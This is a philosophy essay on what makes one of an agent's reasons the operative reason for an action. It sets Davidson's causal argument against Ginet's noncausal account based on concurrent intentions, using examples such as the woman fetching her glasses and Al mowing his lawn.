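# Explaining actions by reasons: is an accompanying intention enough, or must a control mechanism link the reason to the action?

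## The question: which of an agent's reasons explains what she did?

The philosophy of action studies what people do, as opposed to what merely happens to them, and how their reasons explain it. If a neighbour is selling her car because she needs the money, citing that need explains the sale by giving her own reason for it. Philosophers call this a reason explanation. But people often have more reasons for an action than they act on. Philosophers have disagreed about what makes a particular reason the one that explains the action at least since 1963, when the American philosopher Donald Davidson made the question central to the field. Causalists hold that it is the reason that helped to produce or steer the action. Noncausalists deny that a reason explanation needs a causal link of this kind. One of them, Carl Ginet, appeals instead to what the agent intends while she is acting.

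The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* gives an example adapted from Ginet. A woman has left her glasses in a friend's room, where he is asleep. She wants the glasses. She also wants to wake him, because she would like his company, and wants not to wake him, because she knows he needs the sleep. She decides to go in, and does, believing that this will help her get the glasses and help wake him. If she goes in to get her glasses and not to wake him, what makes that true?

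She has both desires and knows that going in will serve both, so these facts don't settle which desire explains her going in. Her steps across the floor might also look the same either way. Yet there seems to be a fact of the matter. If the friend wakes and she tells him she only came in for her glasses, that is either true or false, and he may care whether it is true.

Each of the two desires is a candidate reason, meaning a reason she has that would make sense of her going in, whether or not she acts on it. The desire for the glasses is the operative reason, the one she in fact acts on. Capraru gives a simpler example in *Why are people often rational?*. Amelie has two reasons to travel to Chicago, to meet Carol and to meet Steve, but she travels only to meet Carol. Capraru uses the term "reason selector" for whatever the first reason has and the second lacks. The dispute between causalists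 and noncausalists is largely about what the reason selector is.

There may be more than one operative reason. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, someone vacuums the house early in the morning both because there will be no time later and because the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. They may know that the noise will also disturb a considerate neighbour. That may carry some weight in deciding, but it is not why they vacuum. Similarly, the woman's wish to let her friend sleep may make her walk on tiptoe, but it can't explain why she went in, because it counts against going in.

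### Reasons that justify, motivate and explain

An argument about explanation has to distinguish three senses of "reason". A justifying (or "normative") reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone acts on it. A motivating reason is something the agent takes to count in favour of the action, and in light of which she acts. An explanatory reason is anything that explains why she acted. If a tax on sugary drinks would reduce child obesity, that is a good reason for a government to introduce one, but the government may do so for another reason, such as that several ministers have invested in a low-sugar brand.

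Shakespeare's Othello illustrates the difference between reasons that justify, motivate and explain an action. Othello kills Desdemona because Iago has persuaded him that she is unfaithful. She is faithful, so nothing justifies the killing. Her supposed infidelity is his motivating reason, and his belief in it explains the killing. His jealousy also explains the killing, although he doesn't treat it as a point in favour of killing her.

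On this usage, the woman's desire for her glasses is not, strictly speaking, a motivating reason. She would take the fact that her glasses are in the room to favour going in, and that is a fact about the room rather than her mind. An older usage, which Davidson helped to make standard, identifies the reason with two mental states, a desire or other favourable attitude and a belief about how the action would serve it. Ginet's account of the glasses example also deals with explanations that cite a desire.

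The choice between the two ways of talking matters less here than it might seem, because a causalist who thinks that reasons are facts can say that the agent's *having* the reason causes the action, and leave open what having a reason amounts to. Capraru suggests this wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* makes a similar point about the causal theory in general, which can treat a reason as what a mental state represents.

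### Actions and intentions

Reason explanations explain actions, and many bodily movements are not actions. Wittgenstein asked what is left over if we subtract the fact that someone's arm goes up from the fact that he raises it. A sleeper's arm may go up because somebody tickles him. When he is awake and raises it, the movement may be much the same, but it is something he does. What makes the difference is a separate dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* attributes one simple answer to Descartes, Hobbes and Hume, which is that a desire or an act of will causes the movement.

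The same behaviour can also be described in several ways. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. He does not alert the burglar intentionally. The woman at her friend's door is a harder case because she expects that going in will help to wake her friend. Ignorance therefore cannot be why "to wake him" does not explain her going in.

The man turns on the light *by* flipping the switch. A basic action is one that an agent does without doing something else in order to do it. Raising a hand is the usual example, and giving someone a signal by raising it is a non-basic action. The woman gets her glasses by entering the room, and she enters the room by moving her legs. Philosophers disagree about where such a series stops. Davidson thought it stops at bodily movement: "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature". Noncausalists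 generally think the basic action is mental, often an act of will or "volition". On this view, raising an arm is a complex action in which the mental act brings about the arm's motion, as an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on free will explains. Noncausalists of this sort therefore accept that the will causes the limbs to move, but they think a reason explanation doesn't need a causal link from the desire to the action.

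Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, credits the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe with distinguishing three main uses of the concept of intention: acting with an intention, acting intentionally, and intending to act. A prior intention is one that an agent has before she acts, and she may never act on it. A concurrent intention is one that she has while acting, about that very action, such as the intention that it satisfy a certain desire.

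Philosophers disagree about how prior and concurrent intentions are related. McDowell (2011), in *Some Remarks on Intention in Action*, describes a person standing on a kerb who intends to cross the street when the light turns green. Until the light changes, her intention is a prior one. McDowell holds that when she steps off, the same intention becomes an intention in action, which persists until she reaches the other side, with less and less of the crossing still ahead of it. John Searle, whose theory McDowell uses as a foil, thinks instead that the prior intention starts to generate new intentions, aimed at the movements of her limbs. On either view, people can act intentionally without a prior intention, since they sometimes act on the spur of the moment with only a concurrent one. The woman who fetched her glasses might have planned to do so on the sofa, or she might have turned in at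 the door as she passed it.

McDowell also has a reservation that bears on the words "that very action". Someone halfway across the street is crossing it, even if a bus is about to knock her down. If so, there will never be a completed crossing for her intention to have been about, so he denies that an intention in action is directed at the particular action it is in. This matters for Ginet's account, which depends on what the woman intends *of* her entering the room, but it probably calls for little more than a change of wording. While she is still entering, she can intend that what she is now doing should get her the glasses, and that seems to be all the account requires.

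### The two answers

Causalists answer that the operative reason is the one that helped to cause the action. Two of the woman's desires favour going in. On this view, she went in for her glasses because her desire for them, together with her belief about where they were, was among the causes of her going in, while her wish for company was not, or not in the right way. Davidson holds that the everyday notion of cause, the one people apply to non-psychological affairs, is essential to understanding what it is to act with a reason. For him, causing the action is what makes a reason operative, which is a stronger claim than that operative reasons are always causes. Causalists add that the reason must cause the action in the right way, since a desire might set off behaviour by some freakish route. A number of them try to explain the right way in terms of a control mechanism, a process by which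 a reason or intention starts, sustains or corrects the behaviour it explains. Most philosophers in the field accept some version of the causalist answer.

On Ginet's account, the woman goes in for her glasses if she wanted them beforehand and, as she goes in, remembers that desire and intends of her going in that it satisfy the desire or help to. She does not go in to wake her friend, because she has no such intention about her wish for company, even if she is clearly aware of the wish. These conditions could hold whether or not the desire for the glasses caused her to enter. Hugh McCann, another noncausalist, appeals to the content of her decision instead of a concurrent intention: she decides to go in *for the sake of* getting her glasses. George Wilson and Scott Sehon, also noncausalists, offer teleological explanations, which cite the goal at which her behaviour is directed. They hold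 that being directed at a goal is a feature of behaviour in its own right, which no causal account can replace.

### Action, reason and freedom

Ginet gives separate answers to three easily confused questions about the woman: whether her movement was an action at all, for which reason she did it, and whether she did it freely. He distinguishes basic actions by how they feel to the agent. It seems to her as if she were directly making the event happen, which he calls an "actish" quality. On his view, the concurrent intention instead settles for which reason she acted.

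An objection to one of these answers may therefore not apply to the other. Ginet allows that direct brain stimulation could produce an event with the actish feel in a person with no relevant desire or intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on free will concludes that it is doubtful whether the feel alone is enough for action, which seems fair. But that conclusion doesn't settle which of two desires the woman acted on. Some philosophers also hold that a person can act for no reason, in which case there would be no operative reason to identify.

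The question of freedom causes the most confusion, because Ginet's account of reasons belongs to his work on free will. As an incompatibilist, Ginet holds that nobody acts freely if determinism is true, that is, if the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. He also thinks that free actions are uncaused. If every reason explanation named a cause, nobody would ever act freely for a reason, which is absurd. So he needs reason explanations that don't name causes, but only for free actions. Capraru notes that Ginet is willing to entertain a causalist account of other actions.

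One could accept either answer about the glasses and still be undecided about free will. Someone can act for a reason without acting freely. A drinker with an irresistible craving may open a bottle in order to drink, but Ginet counts irresistible compulsion as ruling out freedom. An incompatibilist can also accept causalism about reasons. Robert Kane, another incompatibilist, holds that choosing for reasons is partly a matter of the choice being caused by the agent's having those reasons. He adds that, in the choices on which freedom ultimately rests, the causes leave it open until the last moment which way the agent will choose.

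The same question arises for a learned policy, the rule an AI system acquires in training that determines what it does given what it observes. Two aims can favour the same output from such a system, much as two desires favour the woman's going in, and we can ask which aim explains the output. We can ask this even though philosophers disagree about when it is right to attribute mental states to artificial systems, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on agency points out.

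## Davidson's argument that the operative reason must be a cause

When Davidson published "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in 1963, most philosophers of action thought that reasons could not be causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will* explains that, on their view, even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not cite the decision as a cause of the kneeling. Alvarez (2013), in *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements*, traces this consensus to Gilbert Ryle, Wittgenstein and his followers. She adds that it was historically unusual, since a causal view of action had prevailed at least since Descartes.

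The anticausalists thought that giving a person's reason explains an action by telling us what the action was. In A. I. Melden's example, a driver raises his arm. Once we learn that he is signalling a turn, the movement makes sense, and we don't seem to need a cause as well. Davidson agreed that reasons redescribe actions, but he denied that this rules out causes, because we often redescribe an event by mentioning its cause, as when we say that an injured man was burned. He also thought that Melden's story gives the driver a reason to raise his arm without showing that he raised it for that reason. A driver who is approaching a turn, knows that he ought to signal and knows how to do it might still raise his arm for some other reason, perhaps to wave to a friend.

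### Primary reasons

For Davidson, a primary reason consists of a "pro attitude" towards actions with a certain property and a belief that the action in question has that property. Pro attitudes include desires, moral views, aesthetic principles, long-standing traits and passing urges. A man's lifelong yen to drink a can of paint counts as a pro attitude even if he never believes that drinking it would be worth doing.

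The belief must concern the action under a particular description. The man who flips a switch and unknowingly alerts a burglar has a primary reason for flipping the switch, because he wants the light on and believes that flipping the switch will turn it on. He has no such reason for alerting the burglar, although on Davidson's view flipping the switch and alerting the burglar are the same event.

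We can know someone's intention without knowing their full primary reason. If James goes to church with the intention of pleasing his mother, he may be going because he enjoys pleasing her or because he thinks it is his duty.

A primary reason always justifies the action in a thin sense, since it shows that the action had something in its favor from the agent's point of view. Davidson's argument starts from the fact that a candidate reason the agent did not act on justifies the action equally well in this sense.

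### The argument

We can set out the argument in four steps, much as Fritts does in *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations*:

1. An agent can have a primary reason for an action, and perform the action, without acting for that reason.
2. So a reason explains an action only if something connects the two besides the fact that the reason favours the action.
3. The best candidate for this further connection is that the reason, or the agent's having it, caused the action.
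4. So the reason that explains an action is a cause of it.

Davidson also puts the point in terms of grammar. A man exercised, *and* he wanted to lose weight and thought that exercise would do it. Davidson argues that we are entitled to replace that "and" with "because" only if the man's desire and belief caused him to exercise.

The causalist Alfred Mele has an example, quoted in *Actions, Reason Explanations, and Values* (Löhrer 2016), that makes the gap harder to overlook. Al wants to mow his lawn this week, and he thinks this morning would be a convenient time. He also wants to repay his neighbour for recently waking him with her mower at dawn, and he believes that mowing this morning would be a suitable way to do it. Each reason independently disposes him to mow this morning, but he does so for only one of them.

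Both reasons meet Davidson's definition. Al has a pro attitude towards mowing at a convenient time and one towards getting even, and he believes that mowing now would serve each. Redescribing what he does doesn't show which reason he is acting on. It may be true both that he is getting the lawn done on a free morning and that he is retaliating in kind against his neighbour, whichever of these gives his reason.

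A causalist can explain the difference by what caused the mowing. If Al is mowing for convenience, his wish to get the lawn done this week and his belief about his schedule caused him to mow, and his grudge did not. This is a claim about what actually moved him, so it doesn't imply that he would have stayed indoors if the morning had been inconvenient. The grudge might then have been enough to send him out.

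### How secure are the first two steps?

Almost everyone accepts step 1. Davidson thinks that people can be mistaken about which of their reasons they acted on. Suppose you want to save Charles pain, you also want him out of the way, and you poison him. You may believe that you did it out of mercy and be wrong. Wittgenstein said that we call someone's reason the one that he gives. Queloz (2018), in *Davidsonian Causalism and Wittgensteinian Anti-Causalism*, reads him as giving the agent an authority that other evidence can override, since people can be insincere or deceive themselves about why they acted. If so, both sides can agree that Al's saying "it was just a good morning for it" doesn't settle the matter.

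One could try to avoid step 2 by stretching the notion of justification, so that a reason justifies an action only when the agent acts because of it. Davidson replies that we would still have to explain what this "because" means. Fritts shows why the "because" matters. Davidson was attacking an approach, which Fritts finds in Wittgenstein and in the philosopher of history R. G. Collingwood, on which to explain an action is to show how it is intelligible as an action. On that approach, it is hard to see how an explanation could be false, as opposed to merely unhelpful. But if Al was getting even, someone who tells the neighbour that he was fitting the lawn into his schedule has told her something false.

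Step 2 requires only some difference between the reason Al acted on and the one he didn't. That difference need not be a further relation between the reason and the action. It might lie in another of Al's mental states, such as an intention, or in a pattern that extends over much of his life.

### Could reasons be causes at all?

Causation cannot be the best candidate if something rules it out. Davidson's opponents thought that several things did, and he spends much of his paper replying to their objections.

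One objection is that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, and wanting to turn on the light seems logically tied to turning it on. Davidson answers that causation relates events, while logical connections hold only between descriptions of them. If A caused B, we can describe A as "the cause of B". The sentence "the cause of B caused B" is then true as a matter of logic, but A still caused B.

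Another objection is that causes require laws, and there don't seem to be any laws about what people do for reasons. Some people give in to threats and others don't. Davidson grants that we have no such laws and doubts that we could ever sharpen our rough generalisations into them. But he points out that we can see a rock break a window without knowing any law that predicts which blows will break which windows. When we say that one event caused another, we are committed only to there being a law that covers the two events under some description, which may not be the one we used. Suppose Tuesday's *Times* reports a hurricane on page 5, and Wednesday's *Tribune* reports the resulting catastrophe on page 13. The event reported on page 5 caused the event reported on page 13, but nobody would look for a law about events reported on those pages.

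Opponents also objected that beliefs and desires are states, and only events can be causes. Davidson replies that we often explain events by citing states, as when we say a bridge collapsed because of a structural defect. He accepts that an event must also have occurred. In Melden's example, he thinks this event was the driver's noticing that his turn was coming up.

These replies seem to me to succeed in showing that nothing about reasons prevents them from being causes. They do not show that reasons are causes, and Davidson relies on step 3 for that.

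### Is causation the best candidate?

Davidson says that, "failing a satisfactory alternative", the best argument for a scheme like his is that it alone promises to account for the connection between reasons and actions. Both Queloz and Kietzmann (2022), in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*, read this as an inference to the best explanation, in which we accept a hypothesis because it explains the facts better than its competitors do. Such an argument gets weaker as the competing explanations get better. Philosophers now usually call Davidson's argument "Davidson's challenge".

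Some competitors come from the tradition Davidson was criticising. Queloz finds one in a story Wittgenstein told in a lecture. Wittgenstein is walking by a river with a student, James Taylor, who suddenly stretches out an arm and pushes him in. Did Taylor do it out of unconscious hatred, or was he pointing at something? We would accept the second explanation if there was a church steeple in view, Taylor had never seemed unfriendly, and he was known to be truthful. On this account, the operative reason is the one that makes best sense of the whole pattern of what a person says and does. Kietzmann finds a similar idea in G. H. von Wright, for whom the operative reason is the one that agrees with the agent's understanding of herself and best fits her character and biography. Kietzmann combines this with Anscombe's notion of practical knowledge, which is people's knowledge of what they are doing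 and why, gained without observing themselves. The operative reason is then the one that figures in this knowledge.

Queloz distinguishes the question of how we can *tell* which reason someone acted on from the question of what *makes it true* that she acted on it. Appeals to pattern are a good answer to the first question, and causalists can accept them. If Al has mowed on free mornings all summer and has never been known to hold a grudge, that is evidence that he is mowing for convenience. I find appeals to pattern less convincing as an answer to the second question. A mild man can do one spiteful thing in his life, on a morning that happened to suit him, and then the pattern favours the wrong reason. A defender of the pattern view could reply that the pattern includes what Al would truthfully say if asked, and perhaps what he would do in other circumstances. But he might be deceiving himself,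 and a causalist will ask why he would say and do these things if not because of the reason that moved him.

### The stalemate reply

Guido Löhrer and Scott Sehon replied more directly in a 2016 article. As Löhrer restates it, the causalist thinks that a causal fact makes it true that Al acted for one reason rather than the other. A noncausalist can say that a different fact makes it true, namely that Al directed his mowing at one goal and not the other. Sehon holds that such facts about goals are basic. Unless there is independent evidence, neither side can use the challenge against the other without assuming what is in dispute.

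The causalist's advantage over this reply is smaller than it may seem. Saying that Al acted for revenge because he directed his behaviour at revenge does sound like a restatement of what we wanted to explain, whereas everybody already believes in causal facts, such as that rocks break windows. But Kietzmann points out that Davidson needs some event, suitably associated with the reason, to have caused the action, and that we have no reason to believe in this event apart from Davidson's own theory. Nobody has observed the revenge or the convenience causing Al to act. A causalist infers that one of them did from the fact that he acted for it.

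Asking what the agent would have done in other circumstances may not tell us which reason he acted on. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' discussion of Sehon's *Free Will and Action Explanation* considers Joe, who turns up his radio either to annoy his wife or to scare the cat. Suppose he would still have turned it up if his wife had been out shopping. That suggests that he wanted to scare the cat. Yet he may have been trying to annoy his wife, and would have thought of the cat only if she had been out. The reviewer uses the case against Sehon, who holds that facts about goals ground what the agent would have done. But it is also a problem for a causalist who thinks that a reason caused an action only if the agent would not have acted without it, because Joe, like Al, would have acted for a second reason if the first had been absent.

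Capraru offers a different sort of evidence. Although he is a causalist, he thinks that Ginet and others have met Davidson's challenge, so he asks instead why people so often do what they have reason to do. If reasons help to cause actions, we should expect this. If they don't, it looks like an enormous coincidence. Independent evidence like this could end a stalemate, and I think it gives some support to the view that reasons are among the causes of what we do. It is less clear that it helps with step 3. Al's mowing fits his grudge as well as it fits his schedule, so the general tendency of actions to fit reasons doesn't explain what makes one of these the reason he acted on. Capraru thinks a version of the argument supports this stronger claim too, but that version needs more than the tendency itself.

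### The objection from Davidson's theory of mental events

Löhrer and Sehon also argue that Davidson in particular is badly placed to meet his own challenge, because of a theory he published in "Mental Events" (1970). Davidson held that whenever one event causes another, a strict law covers them, meaning one without exceptions or qualifications such as "other things being equal". He also held that no strict laws cover events described in psychological terms. But mental events do cause physical ones, as when a decision to mow leads to mowing. He concluded that these mental events must also be physical events, and that the strict laws cover them under their physical descriptions. He called the theory anomalous monism. It is monist because it holds that there is only one kind of event, and anomalous because it holds that no strict laws govern the mental as such. On this theory, we can know that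 a mental event is a physical event without knowing which one.

If Al mowed for revenge, the theory implies that something physical, which we could also describe in terms of his wish for revenge, helped to cause the mowing. If he mowed for convenience, the same goes for his wish to fit the lawn into his week. But we can't use the relevant laws to find out which it was, because they don't mention revenge or convenience, and no strict law matches physical states to desires. It seems that we would have to work out Al's reason in the ordinary way, from what he says and does, and only then conclude that it was the cause. So Löhrer thinks that the theory guarantees a physical cause but can't identify which of the candidate reasons was operative. Hutto (1999) argues similarly in *A cause for concern* that Davidson's causal claim doesn't help explain how we determine which reasons we act for. Kietzmann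 adds that in Davidson's account of how to interpret other people, the interpreter looks for the best fit between the action and the agent's situation and background knowledge, and causes play no part.

Causalists can answer that this confuses Queloz's two questions. Löhrer considers a reply of this sort, on which a causal theory doesn't have to explain individual actions, but only to say which features of the world make one explanation true and another false. I think this reply succeeds against the objection as I have just put it. A fact can make a statement true without helping anyone find out that it's true. If two people throw rocks at a window and only one rock hits it, that rock broke the window, even if nobody was watching and nobody knows the laws of breaking glass.

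This reply doesn't address a related worry. If laws cover mental events only under physical descriptions, one might think that Al's desire moves him only because of its physical features, and that its being a desire *for revenge* makes no difference. Philosophers call this the "qua" problem, because the question is whether mental events cause anything *qua* mental. A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* describes an exchange about it in the essay collection *Reasons and Causes*. Hutto argues that unless Davidson allows that reasons explain in a different way from the causes natural scientists cite, he must either give up causalism or reduce the mental to the physical, and so give up the idea that explanations by reasons answer to norms. John Heil replies that critics have misread Davidson, for whom "mental" and "physical" mark two ways of describing an event, not separate sets of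 features, only one of which can be the cause. The reviewer sides with Heil, citing Davidson's statement that the mental is a conceptual category.

Heil's reading may well be right about Davidson, but it leaves a difficulty about Al. His two reasons are both standing states, and a single event, such as noticing that the grass was dry, might have prompted him to mow. That event would then be a cause of the mowing whichever reason he acted on. To tell the reasons apart, a causalist has to say that noticing the dry grass led to mowing by way of one pair of states and not the other. This is reasonable, since we distinguish in the same way between the crack that made a plate break and a harmless chip in its rim. But which states were relevant doesn't follow from the claim that one event caused another under some law.

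Other causalists do not rely on Davidson's theory of mental events. Alvarez distinguishes two claims that the slogan "reasons are causes" conflates. The first is that explanations by reasons are causal explanations, and the second is that reasons are mental states or events that cause actions. Some philosophers accept only the first, and Queloz argues that even followers of Wittgenstein could accept it if they understood causal explanation broadly enough. Mele allows that the cause cited in an adequate explanation might be a mental state, the neural state that realises it, or a fact about what the agent believes or wants. A causalist of this kind does not need anomalous monism, but she still has to defend step 3 against its rivals.

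### What remains if step 3 is left open

Steps 1 and 2 hold whether or not causation is the best candidate, and they set a requirement for every theory of reason explanation. According to Fritts, a theory has to distinguish the reasons an agent acted on from the larger set of her candidate reasons. It must therefore cite something that is true of Al's operative reason but not of the other one. His desires, his beliefs about what mowing would achieve and the fact that he mowed can't distinguish the two reasons, because they are the same on either story. Whatever the theory cites must also be something that could be absent, so that an explanation that names the wrong reason is false.

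Causalists have to meet this demand too, and saying that the reason caused the action doesn't quite meet it. Davidson says in a footnote that his two conditions, that the agent has a primary reason and that this reason causes the action, are not jointly sufficient. He later gave the example of a climber whose wish to be rid of his companion so unnerves him that he loosens his grip on the rope. The wish causes a movement that would help fulfil it, but the climber doesn't let go for that or any other reason.

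## Ginet's account: a remembered desire and an intention about the action

Carl Ginet looks for the difference between Al's two reasons in what Al intends his mowing to achieve. If Al intends it to pay his neighbour back, and doesn't intend it to fit the lawn into his week, then he is mowing for revenge, whatever caused him to start. Ginet proposed this in a 1989 paper and again the next year in *Reasons Explanation of Action* (1990), a chapter of his book *On Action*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on free will restates the version in the book. An explanation that cites a desire the agent already had is true if two conditions hold:

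- (a) Before acting, the agent had the desire.
- (b) While acting, she remembers that desire and intends of this action that it satisfy the desire, or contribute to satisfying it.

The woman who goes into her friend's room meets both conditions with respect to her glasses. Going in can only contribute to satisfying her desire, since she must still pick up the glasses. The desire may also go unsatisfied, but even if her friend has moved the glasses to the kitchen, she still went in to get them.

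Neither condition mentions causes. Both can hold when the desire leads to the intention and the intention to the action, as may well happen in an ordinary case, but Ginet claims that the truth of the explanation doesn't depend on this. In a passage quoted by Kelsey (2008) in *Freedom and Forfeiture*, Ginet holds that, besides the action itself, an explanation of this sort requires only that the action be "accompanied by an intention with the right sort of content". Causalists disagree, because the woman could meet both conditions even if her desire for the glasses did nothing to get her through the door.

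Anton (2025), in *Must Indeterminate Rational Actions Be Random?*, suggests that Ginet could call reasons causes in a broader sense of the word. Aristotle counted a thing's purpose among its causes, along with its matter, its form and whatever set it in motion (its efficient cause). On this reading, a woman's reason for doing her laundry is a cause of her doing it because it is what the laundering is for. Ginet doesn't adopt this view, and it would not bring him much closer to the causalists, because Davidson's everyday notion of cause, the one that applies when a rock breaks a window, is that of an efficient cause. Anton accepts that Ginet would still deny that reasons are efficient causes.

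### Excluding the wish to wake the friend

The conditions are sufficient for the explanation to be true, but Ginet doesn't claim that they are necessary. An explanation might be true even when the conditions aren't met, so we can't conclude from their not being met that the woman did *not* go in to wake her friend.

Ginet therefore needs a further claim about this example. He holds that, in the circumstances, her wish to wake her friend explains her going in if and only if she intends her going in to satisfy that wish. The circumstances include her awareness of the wish and her belief that going in will help to fulfil it.

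This relies on the everyday distinction between intending a result and expecting it. Someone who drives to work expects to wear down her tyres but doesn't drive in order to do so, even if she would be glad of an excuse to buy new ones. The woman at the door can likewise welcome the prospect of her friend's waking without intending to bring it about. If she intended her going in to serve both desires, Ginet's conditions would hold for both, and she would have two operative reasons.

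The intention also meets the demand that Davidson's argument places on any theory of reason explanation, because it distinguishes the reason the woman acted on from the other candidate, and she might have lacked it. If she had gone in intending to wake her friend and with no intention about her glasses, "I only came in for my glasses" would have been false.

Saying that she intends her going in to get her the glasses is certainly close to saying that she goes in to get them, which is what we wanted to explain, so Ginet's account might seem too easy. But causalists believe in intentions too, and Capraru notes that Ginet, unlike Wilson and Sehon, doesn't seem to assume anything that a naturalist (roughly, someone who thinks that everything belongs to the world the sciences study) would reject. Ginet therefore has to persuade causalists only that an intention they already accept is enough.

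### An intention about this very action

Intending something *of* a particular action is different from intending to do something of a certain kind. Suppose the woman decides to go into her friend's room at some point that evening to get her glasses. Then his phone rings in there, and she hurries in to silence it, planning to come back for the glasses once he is up. As she enters, she remembers wanting her glasses and still intends to enter the room at some point to get them. But she isn't entering it for her glasses, because she doesn't intend *this* entry to get them. If Ginet had required only a general intention, his conditions would have wrongly implied that she was entering for her glasses.

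The agent must also have the intention while she acts, so her reason can change partway through. Al might start mowing because the morning is convenient, then see his neighbour's curtain twitch and carry on out of spite. The example shows that Ginet's account can apply to parts of an action as well as to the whole. It doesn't favour either side, though, because causalists can similarly say that what starts a process need not be what keeps it going.

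### Remembering the desire

The explanation cites a desire that the woman had before she acted, so something has to connect it with what she intends now, and on Ginet's account that is her memory of the desire. Suppose that in the morning she wanted her glasses so that she could read a letter, and then she forgot about the letter. In the evening she wants them again, to watch a film, and goes in to get them. Going in will also let her read the letter, but she can't intend it to satisfy a desire she has forgotten, so only the evening desire meets Ginet's conditions. A causalist may think that a forgotten desire can still move someone without her noticing. The two conditions don't rule this out, since they are only sufficient.

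But remembering may itself be a causal notion, in which case Ginet seems to have let causes back in. Michaelian and Robins, in *Beyond the Causal Theory?*, begin with the natural thought that someone can recall a recent dinner with a friend *because* she experienced it. C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher built a theory of memory on this thought in "Remembering" (1966). Their theory came to dominate the field, partly because it seemed to distinguish remembering from imagining. Suppose a man has lost all memory of a dinner but happens to imagine it exactly as it was. He was there, and he pictures it accurately, but he isn't remembering it. The causal theory can explain why, since the dinner played no part in producing what he now pictures.

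Some philosophers have since moved away from the theory, partly because they doubt that it fits the science of memory. It is also unclear how well it applies to the woman at the door. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on memory quotes Martin and Deutscher's remark about "the complex and partly theoretical nature of our commonplace notion of remembering". A person who wanted her glasses a minute ago and still has this in mind just hasn't forgotten what she wanted, which is hardly the same as recalling an episode from her past.

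But suppose the theory does apply, and she remembers her desire only if it helped cause her present memory of it. For the desire to cause her going in through that memory, the memory would also have to help cause her going in, and Ginet requires only that she have the memory while she goes in. Similarly, a song that someone heard in the morning may cause her to hum as she crosses a room without causing her to cross it.

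Ginet's claim is narrow enough to be consistent with this concession. In a 2016 sentence quoted by Anton, he writes that his condition does not entail a causal connection between the desire and the *action* it explains. He can therefore allow that a desire has all sorts of effects on what the agent remembers or thinks about.

A causalist might make the same point about intention, arguing that we can't say what an intention is without mentioning the behaviour that intentions tend to produce. Ginet could similarly answer that a state may belong to a kind that usually leads to action without having led to this action, just as a pill can be a sleeping pill even if it had no effect on the person who took it last night.

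### Why Ginet wants an account without causes

Ginet's interest in all this comes from his views on responsibility, and in 2016 he set out his motive as an inference:

1. People are morally responsible only for uncaused actions.
2. An explanation of an action by reasons must be a causal explanation.
3. So the actions for which people are responsible are ones they do for no reason.

The conclusion is absurd because someone who deserves credit for giving money to a stranger usually gave it for a reason, and that reason is often why she deserves the credit. Ginet accepts the first premise, so he rejects the second.

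The inference doesn't show which premise to give up. A causalist can agree that the conclusion is absurd, keep the second premise and conclude that people are responsible for actions that have causes. So Ginet needs an independent ground for rejecting the second premise, which his conditions are supposed to provide. They describe how a reason explanation can be true without depending on a causal link between the desire and the action. They don't mention responsibility, so we can assess them without first deciding what it requires.

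In *Reasons Explanation of Action* (1990), Ginet calls an action free if, until it occurs, the agent could have done something else or nothing. He defends incompatibilism, the view that free actions must be undetermined but need not be uncaused. His opponents argued that people can act freely for reasons, and that only determined events can be explained by reasons. Ginet responded with an "adeterministic or anomic account" of reason explanations, where "anomic" means without laws.

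An opponent might propose that there is a law after all, namely that people act on their strongest motive. According to Kelsey, Ginet replied that we can be sure of this only if we define the strongest motive as the one that prevails. If our only evidence that the woman wanted her glasses more than company is that she went in for her glasses, then the supposed law doesn't explain why she did. This is a good reply to that version of the law, but it wouldn't work against someone who could measure the strength of her desires in another way, for instance by how much trouble she would take to satisfy each.

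A causal explanation doesn't need deterministic laws, because a cause might only make an action more likely. So in 1990 Ginet could have answered his opponents by saying, as Robert Kane does, that reasons are causes of this weaker kind. By 2014 he was making the stronger claim that if prior events cause an action without determining it, then whether it occurs is a matter of chance and isn't up to the agent.

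The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on free will describes an objection to this stronger view. Incompatibilists usually say that determinism would take away our ability to do otherwise, or keep us from being the ultimate source of what we do. A cause that leaves the outcome open seems to threaten neither. If the objection is right, a free action doesn't have to be uncaused, even if it can be. Ginet would then lose much of his motive for the account, though it might still be true.

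### From the 2002 paper to the 2016 worry

In a 2002 handbook chapter comparing causalist and noncausalist accounts, Ginet discusses a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. The driver may notice his turn coming up, and intend to signal, some time before he does. He could have signalled at many moments in between for the same reason. This creates a difficulty for Davidson, who had said that noticing the turn was the event that caused the driver to signal. If it was, we may wonder why the signal didn't follow at once.

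Kelsey takes delays like this to be strong evidence that reasons don't cause actions, but the evidence doesn't seem very strong. A crack can be a cause of a bridge's collapse even if it formed years earlier. Similarly, noticing the turn might put the driver into a state that leads him to signal when he reaches a certain tree. The example does support Ginet on a smaller point, which is that we can know why the driver signalled without knowing what prompted him to do it just then. Our confidence in the explanation therefore doesn't depend on having found a triggering event.

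Ginet defended the account in 2008 against criticism by Randolph Clarke. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, he was defending the claim that certain noncausal conditions are sufficient for the truth of *some* reason explanations. That year he also gave an account of decisions, which helps with a problem about where intentions come from. The woman presumably had a reason for coming to intend that her going in should get her the glasses. If we explain her coming to intend this in the same way as her going in, she must have had a second intention, about acquiring the first. Her acquiring the second intention would need explaining too, and so on without end.

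The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry said in 2007 that Ginet had no alternative to offer. Ginet's 2008 account resembles McCann's. If the woman decides to go in for the sake of getting her glasses, that is her reason for deciding, and she needs no second intention, which stops the regress for decisions. But someone who takes a job after weighing a dozen considerations may have decided for most of them, and it is hard to believe that the content of her decision included them all. Mele raised this objection to a similar account in 2003.

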